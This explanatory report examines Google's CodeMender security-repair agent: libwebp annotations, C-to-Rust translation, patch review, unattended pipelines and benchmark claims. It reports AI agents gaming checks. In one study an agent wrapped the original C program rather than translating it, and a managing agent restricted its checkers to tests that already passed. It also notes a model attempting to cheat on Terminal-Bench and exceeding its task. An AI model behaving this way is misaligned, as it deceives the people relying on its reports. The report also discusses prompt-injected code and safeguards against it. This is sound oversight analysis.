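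Without the annotation, the compiler would assume `table` points to a single number and refuse to compile `table[i]`. These errors show the programmer, or an agent, which pointers need attention. *RFC: Enforcing Bounds Safety in C*, by Na, Cloutier and colleagues, explains how the extension keeps the number of annotations down. Inside a function, it turns ordinary pointers into "wide pointers", which carry their own limits. Pointers that pass between functions normally keep their usual size, so the programmer has to annotate those that point to arrays.

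### Annotating libwebp

DeepMind used CodeMender to add these annotations to parts of libwebp, the image library. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the agent had to resolve a compiler error about a pointer named `bit_depths`. The matching change to the library, WebP's *Add fbounds-safety annotations for bit_depths*, traces the pointer through three functions. One already received the array's size as a separate argument, so the annotation could refer to it. Another received no size, so the change used a wide pointer there. Much of the work is finding out how much memory the program reserved and which variable holds that number.

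An annotation in one place often causes errors in another. Hasanzadeh (2025), in *Add fbounds-safety annotations for VP8BitWriter*, describes annotating a buffer that holds compressed data. The build then failed in the function that enlarges the buffer, because libwebp's memory allocator returned a pointer with no stated size. Hasanzadeh, whom DeepMind credits in its CodeMender announcement, fixed the error by stating the size. Another change, in WebP's *Commit Graph*, annotated a sorted list of colours. This caused "cascading errors" in the functions that used the list, so those functions needed annotations too.

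Popa and Flynn wrote that CodeMender automatically corrects compile errors and test failures caused by its own annotations. Their example shows it recovering from a compile error. Test failures deserve at least as much attention, because an incorrect annotation can still compile. For instance, if an annotation gives too small a size, the program will stop when it opens a valid picture. Clang's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* therefore advises developers to run their tests after annotating each file.

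Some annotations also required changes to the code itself. The compiler requires a program to set a pointer and its size side by side, so Hasanzadeh moved several assignments in the code that resizes images. Rearranging code like this can accidentally change the result. DeepMind's example of the LLM judge sending a changed function back to the agent came from this proactive work.

### Would the annotations have stopped CVE-2023-4863?

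Popa and Flynn claimed that the annotations would have made CVE-2023-4863, the flaw behind the iPhone attack, "unexploitable forever", along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of libwebp. The library's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.2 on 13 September 2023, according to WebP's release history. CodeMender added the annotations almost two years later, so the claim is about what would have happened if they had been there earlier.

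The annotations protect only code that developers compile with the option on. libwebp's developers first turned it on for the library's utility code and later for the decoder, as WebP's *Fix -fbounds-safety errors in dec* shows. Both settings apply only if whoever builds the library asks for them, so an app with an ordinary build of libwebp would have gained nothing from the annotations. In March 2026, Clang's adoption guide still described the feature as unavailable in the main version of the compiler, so developers had to use a preview.

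With the option on, an attacker could still send a picture that crashes the app. This is much better than letting the attacker run code on the phone, but it could be a serious problem for a server that processes pictures for thousands of people.

The word "forever" is also too strong for the code that contained the flaw. CVE-2023-4863 was in the part of libwebp that builds Huffman tables, which the library uses to decompress images. In October 2023, a contributor to WebP (2023) explained that low-level functions in such code often rely on known assumptions or on checks made elsewhere, because speed matters. The compiler could not work out some of the limits in this code, so WebP's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in `huffman_utils.c/.h`* "forges" them, meaning the programmer states a size and the compiler trusts it. One pointer has no automatic checks and relies on handwritten ones. If a forged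 size is too large, the checks could still miss an overflow.

The annotations are still a substantial improvement because the compiler rejects unannotated array accesses that a human reviewer might miss. Reviewers can focus on the forged sizes and unchecked pointers, which are easy to find by searching for their names. Popa and Flynn give no figure for how much the extra checks slow libwebp down.

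### Google's claim about memory-safe languages

The launch promise that CodeMender would rewrite older code in memory-safe languages goes much further than adding annotations, but deSouza gave no example of such a rewrite. The libwebp work is not one either, because the annotated library is still written in C.

The preview's documented steps are still only find, verify and fix, with no procedure for translating code into another language. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel did not mention changing languages in July, and in mid-November Google Cloud described a fix as a patch "compatible with the language of your codebase". This suggests that CodeMender patches a C program in C.

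The preview also has no documented procedure for annotating a whole library. A developer could use the `-c` flag to ask for a safer function or data structure, but would still be repairing one finding at a time. Using the flag to ask for a translation into Rust would be an experiment. A C project would also need a new build procedure to compile Rust, and since October CodeMender has restricted build-definition changes that are unrelated to the flaw.

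### How well AI translates C into Rust

Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. It also adds bounds checks to array accesses where needed. Programmers can bypass some of these protections by marking code as `unsafe`, and a translation from C that uses `unsafe` everywhere keeps many of C's dangers.

Older translation tools have this problem. C2Rust converts C into Rust by fixed rules and can handle large programs, but *ORBIT* (2026), which presents its own AI-based translation system, describes the result as "saturated with unsafe blocks". *C2RustXW* (2026) adds that such tools often preserve a program's behaviour because the new code imitates C. A company could therefore have a Rust program that passes all its tests but is hardly safer than the C original.

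Language models can reorganise C code to suit Rust. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes SACTOR, a 2025 tool that first produces a Rust version close to the original C and then rewrites it to remove the unsafe blocks. Other tools try to translate whole projects, and *Req2Rust* (2026) extends this work to C++.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, give some of the most detailed results. Their system, Reboot, uses a team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first removes features from the C program until only a tiny working version remains. It translates that version, then restores the features in Rust a few at a time, testing the program at each stage. Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. None of the translations contained unsafe blocks, and all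 of them passed every test the agents had been given. The researchers then ran new tests that the agents had never seen:

| Program | Lines of C | New tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 79% | 36 hours | $714 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 79% | 28 hours | $463 |
| wren | 8,325 | 92% | 46 hours | $950 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 70% | 46 hours | $971 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 75% | 45 hours | $958 |
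| pocketpy | 23,271 | 62% | 91 hours | $1,782 |

Across the six programs, about a quarter of the new tests failed. The original tests were fairly thorough, covering 74% to 88% of the lines of C code. A company that relied on similar tests would have judged all six translations complete and discovered the differences only when customers ran into them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, so newer models would probably do better, but they would need to be much better before a company could replace an important program without extensive new testing.

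The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, before translating it to Rust. The translation eliminated 14 and turned four others into less dangerous failures, such as running out of memory. The remaining two let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls. Rust does not prevent this. The model may have reproduced some of the published fixes from its training data, so Rust may not account for all of the improvement.

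The translated programs were also slower. In five of the six, the typical test took 28% to 51% longer than in C. Total running time across all the tests rose by 16% to 162%, depending on the program. Wang and colleagues had not tried to optimise the Rust code.

They also tried translating the programs without the gradual approach, and the translation of pocketpy, the largest program, failed twice. In the first attempt, an agent built a program that ran the original C program internally instead of translating it. This program would behave just like the original but be no safer, so tests of behaviour alone would not reveal the missing translation. In the second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

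Project size still severely limits full translation, which has to reproduce all of the code, while a patch can leave almost all of it unchanged. DeepMind's early CodeMender patches went into projects with up to 4.5 million lines of code, nearly 200 times the size of pocketpy. Translations of programs that do several things at once are also hard to compare with the originals, because the results can depend on timing. *ORBIT*'s evaluation excluded multi-threaded programs and those with graphical interfaces partly for this reason.

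### Changes that affect other programs

Wang and colleagues mainly translated standalone programs. A library such as libwebp is harder to rewrite because other programs depend on its interface, meaning the functions they can call and the data they must supply.

Suppose a library has a function `read_picture(data)` that cannot check for an overflow because it does not receive the data's size. Changing it to `read_picture(data, size)` makes the check possible, but every program that calls the function must then supply the size. If a company installs the new library without updating and recompiling those programs, they will still pass only the data, and the library may treat an unrelated value as the size and read far too much memory.

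Wide pointers cause a similar problem because they take up two or three times as much space as ordinary pointers, so a program compiled for the old layout would misread them. At the boundary between programs, Na and colleagues instead use annotations such as `__counted_by`, which refer to a size that the program already supplies and leave the layout unchanged. Keeping the old layout can leave pointers unchecked, as in libwebp's Huffman code, where the developers could not record a pointer's limits without changing the interface.

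Even within libwebp, annotations in the utility code caused errors in the decoder that calls it, and developers had to update both. This was easy because the code is in one repository, but a company's programs may be in dozens of repositories with different owners. In that case, the usual solution is to add a new function beside the old one, move each program to the new function, and delete the old one when nothing uses it. Programs that haven't moved yet are still exposed to the flaw.

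Translating a library into Rust does not remove this difficulty. The Rust version can offer the same functions to C programs, but those programs will still pass it ordinary C pointers. If a caller gives the wrong size, Rust cannot detect the mistake from the pointer alone.

The dependency analysis that deSouza promised at launch could save a lot of time, especially if Wiz can identify where each version of a library is running. But Google's CodeMender documentation does not describe a command that changes and tests several repositories together, so a company that changes a shared library should build and test every program that uses it before releasing the new version.

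## Reviewing, merging and releasing the fixes

When `cm fix` succeeds, the patch is only in the developer's working copy of the code. The vulnerable version is still running wherever the company installed it. Someone has to check the patch, merge it into the shared code and release it.

### Inspecting and saving the patch

In August 2026, Google Cloud documented four commands for this stage ("vcs" stands for version control system, such as Git):

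- `cm vcs status` lists the files that CodeMender changed or created.
- `cm vcs diff` shows the agent's uncommitted changes line by line.
- `cm vcs stage` marks the changes for the developer's next commit, which will record them in the project's history.
- `cm vcs reset` discards the changes CodeMender made in the current session.

Google says the reset restores the repository to its "baseline state". It doesn't specify what happens to a developer's uncommitted work in the same files, so it is safer to commit that work or set it aside before running `cm fix`. Committing each repair separately lets the team reverse a bad patch without losing the good ones.

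In most companies, the developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared code. Colleagues can read, comment on and approve the diff, while the CI/CD pipeline builds and tests the proposed version. The pipeline's checks repeat some of CodeMender's work, but colleagues may have changed related code since CodeMender tested the patch. The pipeline can also run any tests that CodeMender's sandbox blocked.

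The finding and the exploit are on the machine of the developer who ran CodeMender, so the colleague who reviews the pull request sees only the diff unless the developer adds more. A useful pull request would describe the flaw and include the exploit's output before and after the patch. If many people can read the pull request, the exploit script belongs in a restricted ticket until the fix is released.

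### Questions for the reviewer

The questions below start with the one that usually takes least time to answer.

1. **Did the exploit fail for the right reason?** It should work on the old code and fail on the patched code. It will also fail if the patched program doesn't start, so the reviewer should read the output. Some patches will arrive without an exploit, because Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* advises teams to skip that step when a low-risk fix would take less time.
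2. **Does the patch remove the cause?** The reviewer should be able to describe the programming mistake in a sentence and point to the line that corrects it. If the patch only adds a check where the program crashed, the reviewer should look for other routes to the same mistake.
3. **What does the program now do differently?** Deleted lines deserve attention first, because they may have contained a feature or a safeguard. New limits and new error messages come next.
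4. **Which inputs has nobody tried?** Good candidates are empty values, values on either side of a new limit, and unusual values that the program should accept. According to Google Cloud, CodeMender's test runs "might include" dynamic analysis and fuzz testing. The documented steps for `cm fix` include neither.
5. **Does the patch change anything unrelated?** Edits to tests, build files or deployment scripts need their own explanation.

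A case at the data company Snowflake shows why deleted lines matter. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes a commit made on 18 June 2026 to an automated workflow in one of Snowflake's public repositories. The commit, which listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as a co-author, removed code that safely handled text from outsiders and replaced it with code that let any GitHub user run commands in the workflow. Five days later, an AI agent from Wiz found the flaw and used it to reach Snowflake's internal issue tracker. Snowflake restored the safe version the same day and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had got in.

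The diff showed that the safeguard was removed, so a reviewer who asked why could have caught the mistake. Nagli doesn't describe how Snowflake reviewed the change, so it is unclear whether a reviewer missed the problem or nobody looked closely.

### Releasing the patch

Google Cloud advises companies to automate the steps between testing and release. For updates to outside libraries, it also recommends canary deployments, in which a company first releases the new version to a small share of its machines or users. If something goes wrong, the company restores the old one before most customers notice.

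The same method suits CodeMender's patches, although it won't catch everything. In the earlier example of the program that saves customer records, a canary would soon expose a patch that rejected valid records, because customers would see errors. It could easily miss the patch that cut records short without causing an error.

A slow rollout also gives attackers time. According to Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, attackers now use autonomous systems built on language models to scan software updates, identify the flaw each one repairs, and build an attack for it. The danger is greatest for open-source projects and software that customers install themselves, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions. Developers of such software should have the release ready before they publish the patch. A company that patches a website on its own servers reveals much less,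 so a few hours of canary testing is less risky.

### What can happen without a person

In July, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel wrote that developers review and approve CodeMender's patches "before any code is committed to the repository". But Google Cloud also offers CodeMender for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to approve anything. According to Google Cloud's August setup guide, customers can turn off the prompts for commands and file writes in these pipelines.

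The promise and the settings are compatible because they apply to different steps:

| Step | Can it happen without a person? |
|---|---|
| Scan the code, build it and run exploits | Yes, with the prompts off |
| Write a patch to the working copy | Yes, with `-y` or with `confirm_writes` set to `false` |
| Stage the patch | Yes, if a script runs `cm vcs stage` |
| Commit the patch and push it to the shared repository | Google says CodeMender does not do this automatically, but a customer's script can |
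| Merge the patch | Only if the repository's rules allow merging without approval |
| Release the patch | Only if the pipeline releases merged code automatically |

A company could write a pipeline that runs `cm fix -y` and then uses Git commands to commit and push the result. Google's guides don't describe any check in CodeMender that would stop this, so the safeguard is the company's own rules for its repository. Google Cloud recommends requiring a review by authorised colleagues, "especially human reviewers", and removing any option to bypass it.

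Google is also inconsistent about what CodeMender delivers. In one answer on the product page, Google Cloud says all patches arrive as local diffs, but elsewhere on the page it says CodeMender also generates pull requests. A pull request contains at least one commit on a separate branch, so the developer approves the patch after the first commit but before the merge. This doesn't affect the running software, but a public repository could reveal the flaw as soon as the branch appears.

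At launch, deSouza called the approach "autonomy under human supervision". That fairly describes the default settings, where the agent does most of the work and a developer decides what to do with the result. If a company turns the prompts off, supervision starts at the pull request, and if it also allows automatic merging and release, nobody supervises the patch.

A team that wants unattended repairs can reduce the risk by splitting the work into two jobs. The repair job runs CodeMender in a new container that has no password or key for the shared repository, and saves the diff. The publishing job, which contains no AI agent, applies the diff to a new branch and opens a pull request from an account that cannot merge. It can also flag any diff that changes tests or the pipeline's own files. If text planted in the code misleads the agent, the bad change reaches the repository as a pull request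 that a reviewer can reject.

Wiz's *Closing the Security Gap in the Age of Agentic Coding* describes plugins the company sells that could serve as another check. They scan code when a developer or an AI agent commits or pushes it, even if the agent is running without prompts. By default they only warn, which is of little use in a job that nobody is watching, so a company would need to turn on the mode that blocks the commit.

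### How Wiz's Green Agent directs CodeMender

In AI Threat Defense, a patch request can come from Wiz's Green Agent, which investigates security problems in a company's cloud systems. According to Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, it traces a problem through cloud resources, permissions, network paths and code changes to find the cause. It then recommends "Remediate" or "Ignore", gives a confidence score, names the likely owner and writes a repair plan. If a step might make a service unavailable, the agent marks it as suggested or optional and explains how to undo it.

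In the workflow Google Cloud describes, the Green Agent alerts the security team through its ticketing system and sends the plan to CodeMender. CodeMender writes the patch, tests it in a sandbox and opens a pull request. A developer reviews the pull request and clicks to deploy the change.

The plan includes information that CodeMender could not get from the source code. Suppose the same vulnerable code appears in a company's public payment page and its internal tool for booking meeting rooms. Wiz's map of the company's systems shows that outsiders can reach the payment page, so it should be fixed first. Knowing the owner also saves time.

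Reviewing pull requests doesn't catch problems wrongly marked "Ignore", because an ignored problem never produces a diff. Wiz says the Green Agent considers whether a company ignored similar problems in the past. This avoids repeating the same debates, but it could also repeat a past mistake. Google Cloud suggests that senior engineers review a small random sample of findings, and it would make sense to include some that the Green Agent recommended ignoring.

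It is unclear exactly when the connection between the two agents became available. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel described it in the present tense in July, while Infosecurity Magazine listed it as a future feature. By November, Help Net Security was reporting that teams could use the Green Agent and CodeMender together to repair flaws. The connection therefore seems to exist, although Wiz announced the Green Agent, like CodeMender, as a public preview. In Wiz's illustration of a coding agent carrying out a Green Agent plan, Anthropic's Claude opens the pull request. A customer who wants to use CodeMender instead should ask to see it working with the Green Agent.

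### Recording which model wrote a patch

If a model turned out to make a particular kind of mistake, the company could use the labels that deSouza promised for repaired libraries to find every patch that model had written, check which ones were running in production, and review them again. But the CodeMender guides to setup and fixing don't describe a labelling feature. In July, Google still listed observability and audit features as future work, according to Constellation Research.

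Google's servers are no substitute for a company's own records, because Google Cloud does not keep findings or patches in long-lived databases. Until the labels arrive, a team can put the details in the commit message. Here is an invented example:

```
Reject customer records over 4,096 bytes

Finding: 142
Patch-Model: gemini-3.8-flash
Patch-Date: 2026-11-24
CodeMender-Version: 0.23.0
Exploit-After-Patch: failed, output in restricted ticket
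Reviewed-By: A. Developer
```

If the build system also labels each release with the commit it came from, the team can trace a patch from the repository to the machines running it.

### How reviewers treat AI-written security changes

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers on GitHub merged AI coding agents' security-related pull requests less often than the agents' other pull requests, and took longer to review them. The size of the difference varied between agents and programming ecosystems. The study attributes the difference to closer human scrutiny, which seems plausible, although security changes may also be harder to get right. Either way, a company should probably not expect its developers to approve security patches as fast as routine changes.

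Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, started with more than 33,000 AI-written pull requests and identified 675 (about 2%) as security-related. They found that these changes introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses:

- inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker may be able to use to slow a program down
- injection flaws
- path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

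A reviewer can look for these three. Rabbi and Turzo also found that the quality of the commit message had little effect on whether reviewers accepted a change or how long they took. Earlier studies of human-written pull requests found a stronger effect. A detailed message like the one above may therefore not speed up the review, but it should help a later audit.

Acceptance rates and waiting times don't show how many errors reviewers miss, since a merged patch can still be wrong. Careful reviewers can catch errors that automatic checks miss, as the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study did. But those experts were assessing patches for research, and a developer with a long queue and other work may be less thorough.

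A company could test its reviewers by giving them a set of patches, including some it knows are wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they approve. It should do this in a separate copy of the repository so that nobody merges a bad patch by accident.

### Can a fix take minutes instead of weeks?

The following timeline is invented, but it shows how much of the total delay a faster patch can remove.

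| Stage | Developer writes the patch | CodeMender writes the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test | 7 days | 30 minutes |
| Wait for review, then review | 2 days | 2 days |
| Release | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Total** | **14 days** | **About 7 days** |

CodeMender removes almost all of the writing time, which halves the total. Review and release take up almost all of the remaining week, so an even faster agent would make no noticeable difference. If the company reviewed urgent patches within four hours and released them within a day, the total would fall to a little over a day. That would require changes to staffing and the release process, which CodeMender does not provide.

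"Minutes" could be accurate for writing and testing a patch. It could also be accurate when CodeMender catches a flaw before a developer commits the code, because no vulnerable version is running and there is nothing to release. Wiz similarly claims that repairs which once took days "can now take minutes". In its example, a pull request arrives minutes after a security engineer requests it, and the engineer still has to review it.

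Some live repairs are quick. Snowflake fixed its workflow on the day Wiz reported the flaw, but the fix was a small change to a script in a repository, and customers didn't have to install a new version. For larger repairs, a company can often reduce the danger before the patch is ready, for instance by taking an exposed service off the internet. The Green Agent's plans can include such steps, which give reviewers more time.

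A two-day review queue also depends on patches arriving at a manageable rate. If CodeMender produces 200 patches in its first week and each takes 30 minutes to review, the team has 100 hours of work. Five developers who each spend two hours a day on reviews would need 10 working days to finish. The team should start with severe flaws in systems that outsiders can reach.

Faster reviews would shorten the queue but could let more wrong patches through. If one patch in eight is wrong, as in the earlier example, 25 of the 200 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 20 of those will approve the other five. Cutting each review to 15 minutes would save 50 hours, but if reviewers then caught only 15 of the wrong patches, they would approve 10.

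## What Google's published results show

Google's announcements and documentation for CodeMender don't report how often the agent's fixes are correct, which affects how many wrong patches a reviewer has to catch. They include many other results, but most measure how well Google's models find flaws, and several come from systems other than CodeMender.

### The 72 open-source fixes

The earliest result is a total of 72 fixes, reported in October 2025. Popa and Flynn described them as "upstreamed", meaning that open-source projects had merged them into their own code. The merges are useful evidence because maintainers can reject patches.

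The total of 72 merged patches doesn't show how often CodeMender succeeds, because Popa and Flynn did not say how many patches the agent wrote. The agent's automatic checks removed some candidates, and DeepMind's researchers reviewed the rest before submitting any. Getting 72 patches merged out of 80 would make CodeMender very reliable, while 72 out of 720 would mean the researchers had to throw out many bad ones.

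Google's published results don't include an acceptance rate for CodeMender's patches. Popa and Flynn wrote that projects had accepted "many" of the patches DeepMind submitted, but didn't say how many it had submitted. They also didn't separate repairs of known flaws from preventive changes such as the libwebp annotations.

Google promised to publish technical papers "in the coming months" and to respond to feedback from the open-source community. Its two main CodeMender announcements in July 2026, on the preview and on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, did not update the total or report what maintainers thought of the patches.

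### Results for finding flaws

Google published much more detail about discovery. In July 2026 it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its first cyber model for CodeMender, on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript code from web pages. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, compared it with the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running each model the same number of times:

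| Model | Different confirmed issues found in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Flash Cyber found 55 issues, including ten that neither of the other models found. Ordinary Flash found 47. Flash Cyber found at most 45 of those, so it missed at least two, and a team could find more issues by running both models.

Popa and Flynn didn't say how many times they ran each model in the test or how many false alarms each one raised. A model that finds 55 real issues in 60 reports is far more useful than one that finds them in 600. A "confirmed" issue also isn't necessarily one that an attacker could exploit.

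TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out that CodeMender's documentation did not yet list Flash Cyber. The 47 issues are therefore a better guide than the 55 to what an ordinary customer might have found in July.

Google also used CyberGym, a benchmark that tests agents on hundreds of real vulnerabilities. This test did include CodeMender, which could call Flash Cyber up to five times before producing one final report. If each call independently had a 40% chance of success, five calls would raise the chance of at least one success to about 92%. The real gain would be smaller because calls to the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. The agent also has to identify which attempt succeeded.

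This is a reasonable way to use a cheap model, but it makes the comparison with other companies' models harder to interpret. Google took those models' scores from the companies' own reports, and the companies may have used different set-ups. Popa and Flynn described CodeMender's result as "competitive" with much larger models.

Another weakness of a public benchmark is that a model may have already seen the vulnerabilities in it. Google trains its cyber models using its records of past open-source vulnerabilities. It avoided this problem in its test on Chrome's commit scanner, which checks new code changes, by using undisclosed vulnerabilities. Flash Cyber did much better than ordinary Flash in that test too. The comparison included no competing models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, because they refused the task on safety grounds.

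In September, Google replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. SC Media reported that it scored 86.2% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym covers only C and C++, so Google also ran an internal discovery test across 20 programming languages, where the success rate was over 70%. That rate could vary widely by language, since a model that scored 90% in half the languages and 50% in the other half would average 70%.

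Google's security researchers have also had some striking individual successes. In July, Popa and Flynn reported that one team took two hours with Flash Cyber to find flaws that would let an attacker run code through Google's public interfaces. In September, the same team used the newer model to find a critical flaw in less than two hours, work that usually takes months. Because these cases show the models at their best, they can't be used to estimate how often such searches find nothing.

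### Results for fixing flaws

The main public test of vulnerability repair is CWE-Bench, which the AI company Collinear runs. It requires an agent to remove a vulnerability while keeping the program working, which is close to what a CodeMender customer wants.

Google reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber fixed 47.2% of the CWE-Bench flaws on the first attempt, compared with 47.8% for an unnamed "leading frontier model". The difference is too small to matter, and Google promoted its model as much cheaper to run. But both models failed to fix more than half of the flaws on the first attempt, and CodeMender's default model, the ordinary 3.8 Flash, may do worse than the Cyber version.

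Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of October with results for all three of CodeMender's steps. The table uses Google DeepMind's scores to compare the new model with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous large model, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | Task | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit flaws | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
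| CWE-bench | Fix flaws | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

Carbon improved much more at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Cyber Security 360's *Gemini 4 Carbon, Google porta gli agenti AI nella caccia alle falle* (2026) notes this gap and suggests it exists because proving that a flaw exists can be fairly quick, while removing it everywhere it occurs takes further checks. Google had said in September that it prioritised fixing over exploitation when developing 3.8 Flash Cyber. The Carbon results suggest that attack skills can improve quickly even at a company that wants to favour defenders. They don't contradict Google's statement, because Carbon is a different model and points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent.

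A three-point lead on CWE-bench is also weak evidence that Carbon writes better fixes than its rivals, because Google DeepMind's table doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 100, Carbon would have fixed three more flaws than GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Google ran the three tests without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Carbon still failed 45% of the ExploitGym tasks. Ordinary customers get Carbon with its safety filters on, so they may see worse results, especially in verification.

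The newest results are for Gemini 4 Neon, which CodeMender has supported since 23 November. On "CWE-Bench v2", Neon scored 70.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 66.0%. Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% in the October table, so the two versions of the benchmark may be about equally hard, and Neon and Carbon may be about equally good at fixing flaws.

The September score is harder to compare with the later ones. The highest score for a competing model in Google's announcements rose from 47.8% in September to 68.0% in October. Newer models could explain the increase, but so could a change in the benchmark or in how Google ran it.

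These percentages roughly correspond to *p* in the earlier formula, the share of candidate patches that are correct. They don't measure the share of wrong patches a developer would see, because CodeMender tests its patches and should discard many of the failures. Carbon's 71% is close to the 70% in the formula's first example, where one in eight accepted patches was wrong. With the same hypothetical checks and *p* at 47.2%, about 27% of accepted patches would be wrong.

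### The Chrome comparisons

Google's most impressive repair figures come from its Chrome security team. In September, the team found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced "2.6 times more correct patches" for Chrome vulnerabilities than the best commercial models, which were much larger. In October, it reported that Carbon was more than 10 times better than another lab's large model at producing high-quality fixes.

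These results are relevant because they concern real flaws in a large and complicated program. But Google named none of the competing models and did not say how many flaws the team used. It also did not define "correct" or "high-quality". A correct patch might be one that passed the tests, one that an engineer approved, or one that Chrome released. As the studies of AI-written patches showed, the choice of definition can change the success rate by 20 percentage points or more.

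A ratio also doesn't show the success rates. For example, 26 correct patches against 10 is a ratio of 2.6 whether the models attempted 30 flaws or 300. But a ratio does limit what the rates can be. If each model in the September test wrote one patch for each flaw in the same set, the larger models fixed at most 38% of the flaws, because otherwise the smaller model would have fixed more than 100%. If "10 times better" in October means ten times as many good fixes, the other lab's model fixed less than 10%.

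That would be surprisingly low for a leading model, since several of them fixed about two thirds of the flaws on CWE-bench. The Chrome flaws may have been much harder, or the competing model may have refused some of the requests, as newer models had refused the commit-scanning test in July. Google left those models out of the July chart but did not explain how it handled refusals in the patching comparisons. A customer choosing a model would want to know whether the competitor wrote bad patches or none.

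Google's other internal results for Carbon are more about how the model behaves while it works. According to Help Net Security, Carbon attempted to cheat in 0.4% of runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and never succeeded. Google also reported a 26% drop in actions that went beyond the task. Both results matter for repairs because an agent might cheat by weakening a test, and unrelated edits make a patch harder to review. Carbon was also more than twice as successful as Argon at generating secure code, though this is a different skill from repairing existing code.

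### How Google uses AI on its own code

Google uses AI agents to protect very large codebases, which suggests it trusts them with serious work. The published figures come from several systems, and only some of the figures involve CodeMender.

The Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The average rose from fewer than 47 per version to 536. Language models now draft possible fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. The total can't be credited to CodeMender, because the team describes its own agents for writing fixes, and people and other tools also contributed.

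Chrome's process includes steps that Google doesn't document for `cm fix`. One agent writes several candidate fixes, and a "critic" agent picks the best and sends it back for improvement. Other agents write new tests and run them on the platforms Chrome supports before a developer reviews the fix. Chrome's good results may depend on these steps, so customers who run `cm fix` may not get the same results.

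The Chrome team mentions CodeMender only in connection with finding vulnerabilities. CodeMender and Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding vulnerabilities, run every 24 hours on new code changes. In May 2026, they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching the released browser, including a critical one. The team did not say how many each agent caught.

Google's infrastructure team works on a larger scale. Its agents scan every change to hundreds of millions of lines of code and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). The monthly figure counts flaws caught before release, so it provides little evidence of the quality of any patches.

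Betz and Shah (2026) describe Google Cloud's own repair process more fully in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. The process uses four agents. The first reproduces the crash, the second traces what led to it, the third writes a patch, and the fourth rebuilds the program and runs its tests. A human reviewer sees only the patches that pass. Afterwards, another agent studies the logs and the reviewers' comments and stores lessons for later repairs. Betz and Shah write that this has raised the success rate of fixes, but they give neither the old rate nor the new one. They also don't mention CodeMender as part of the process.

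Google reports that when teams simply ask an AI model to look for flaws, fewer than 7% of the reports are real, so a developer would have to read at least 14 reports, on average, to find one genuine flaw. Google Cloud's remedy is a framework called Mantis, in which several agents review each finding and test it with an exploit. The low figure supports Google's general argument that a model needs a good harness, but it doesn't measure how much CodeMender's harness helps. Google's CodeMender documentation doesn't include a before-and-after comparison.

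### What customers have said

Google's July announcement, by Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, includes statements from three companies. Thales, a French defence and technology group, provided another in November. Google chose which statements to publish, so they are unlikely to include complaints.

Scott Ponte, head of security operations at the financial company Robinhood, made the strongest of the four statements. He said CodeMender found critical vulnerabilities that Robinhood's other AI tools "completely missed", and that its fixes did not disrupt "core business logic". Only Ponte vouched for how the repaired software behaves, but he didn't say how many fixes Robinhood had applied or how long it had watched them in use.

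Iain Mulholland, Salesforce's chief information security officer, said CodeMender shortens the path from a confirmed flaw to a tested fix, but he gave no times.

Ashwin Kannan, an AI engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, called CodeMender fast, comprehensive and "genuinely ambitious about closing the loop from detection to fix", though calling a tool ambitious is not the same as saying it works.

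Ivan Fontarensky, a technology chief in Thales's cybersecurity business, gave the only number. According to Help Net Security, he said an early evaluation showed "the potential to reduce vulnerability discovery time by over 95%". Thales experts would still oversee validation and repair.

The 95% reduction at Thales applies only to the time spent finding a flaw. If a company takes one day to find a flaw and 14 days to fix it and release the patch, that reduction cuts the total from 15 days to just over 14, a saving of about 6%. Fontarensky also credited Google's Fairwind Program, so a company outside it might save less.

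Two of the four companies have other business with Google Cloud. The security updates Google announced alongside the Thales statement included a malware scanner powered by Palo Alto Networks and firewall rules that use threat intelligence from Thales's Imperva business. Their statements may still be accurate, but they are not independent reviews.

### What outsiders have questioned

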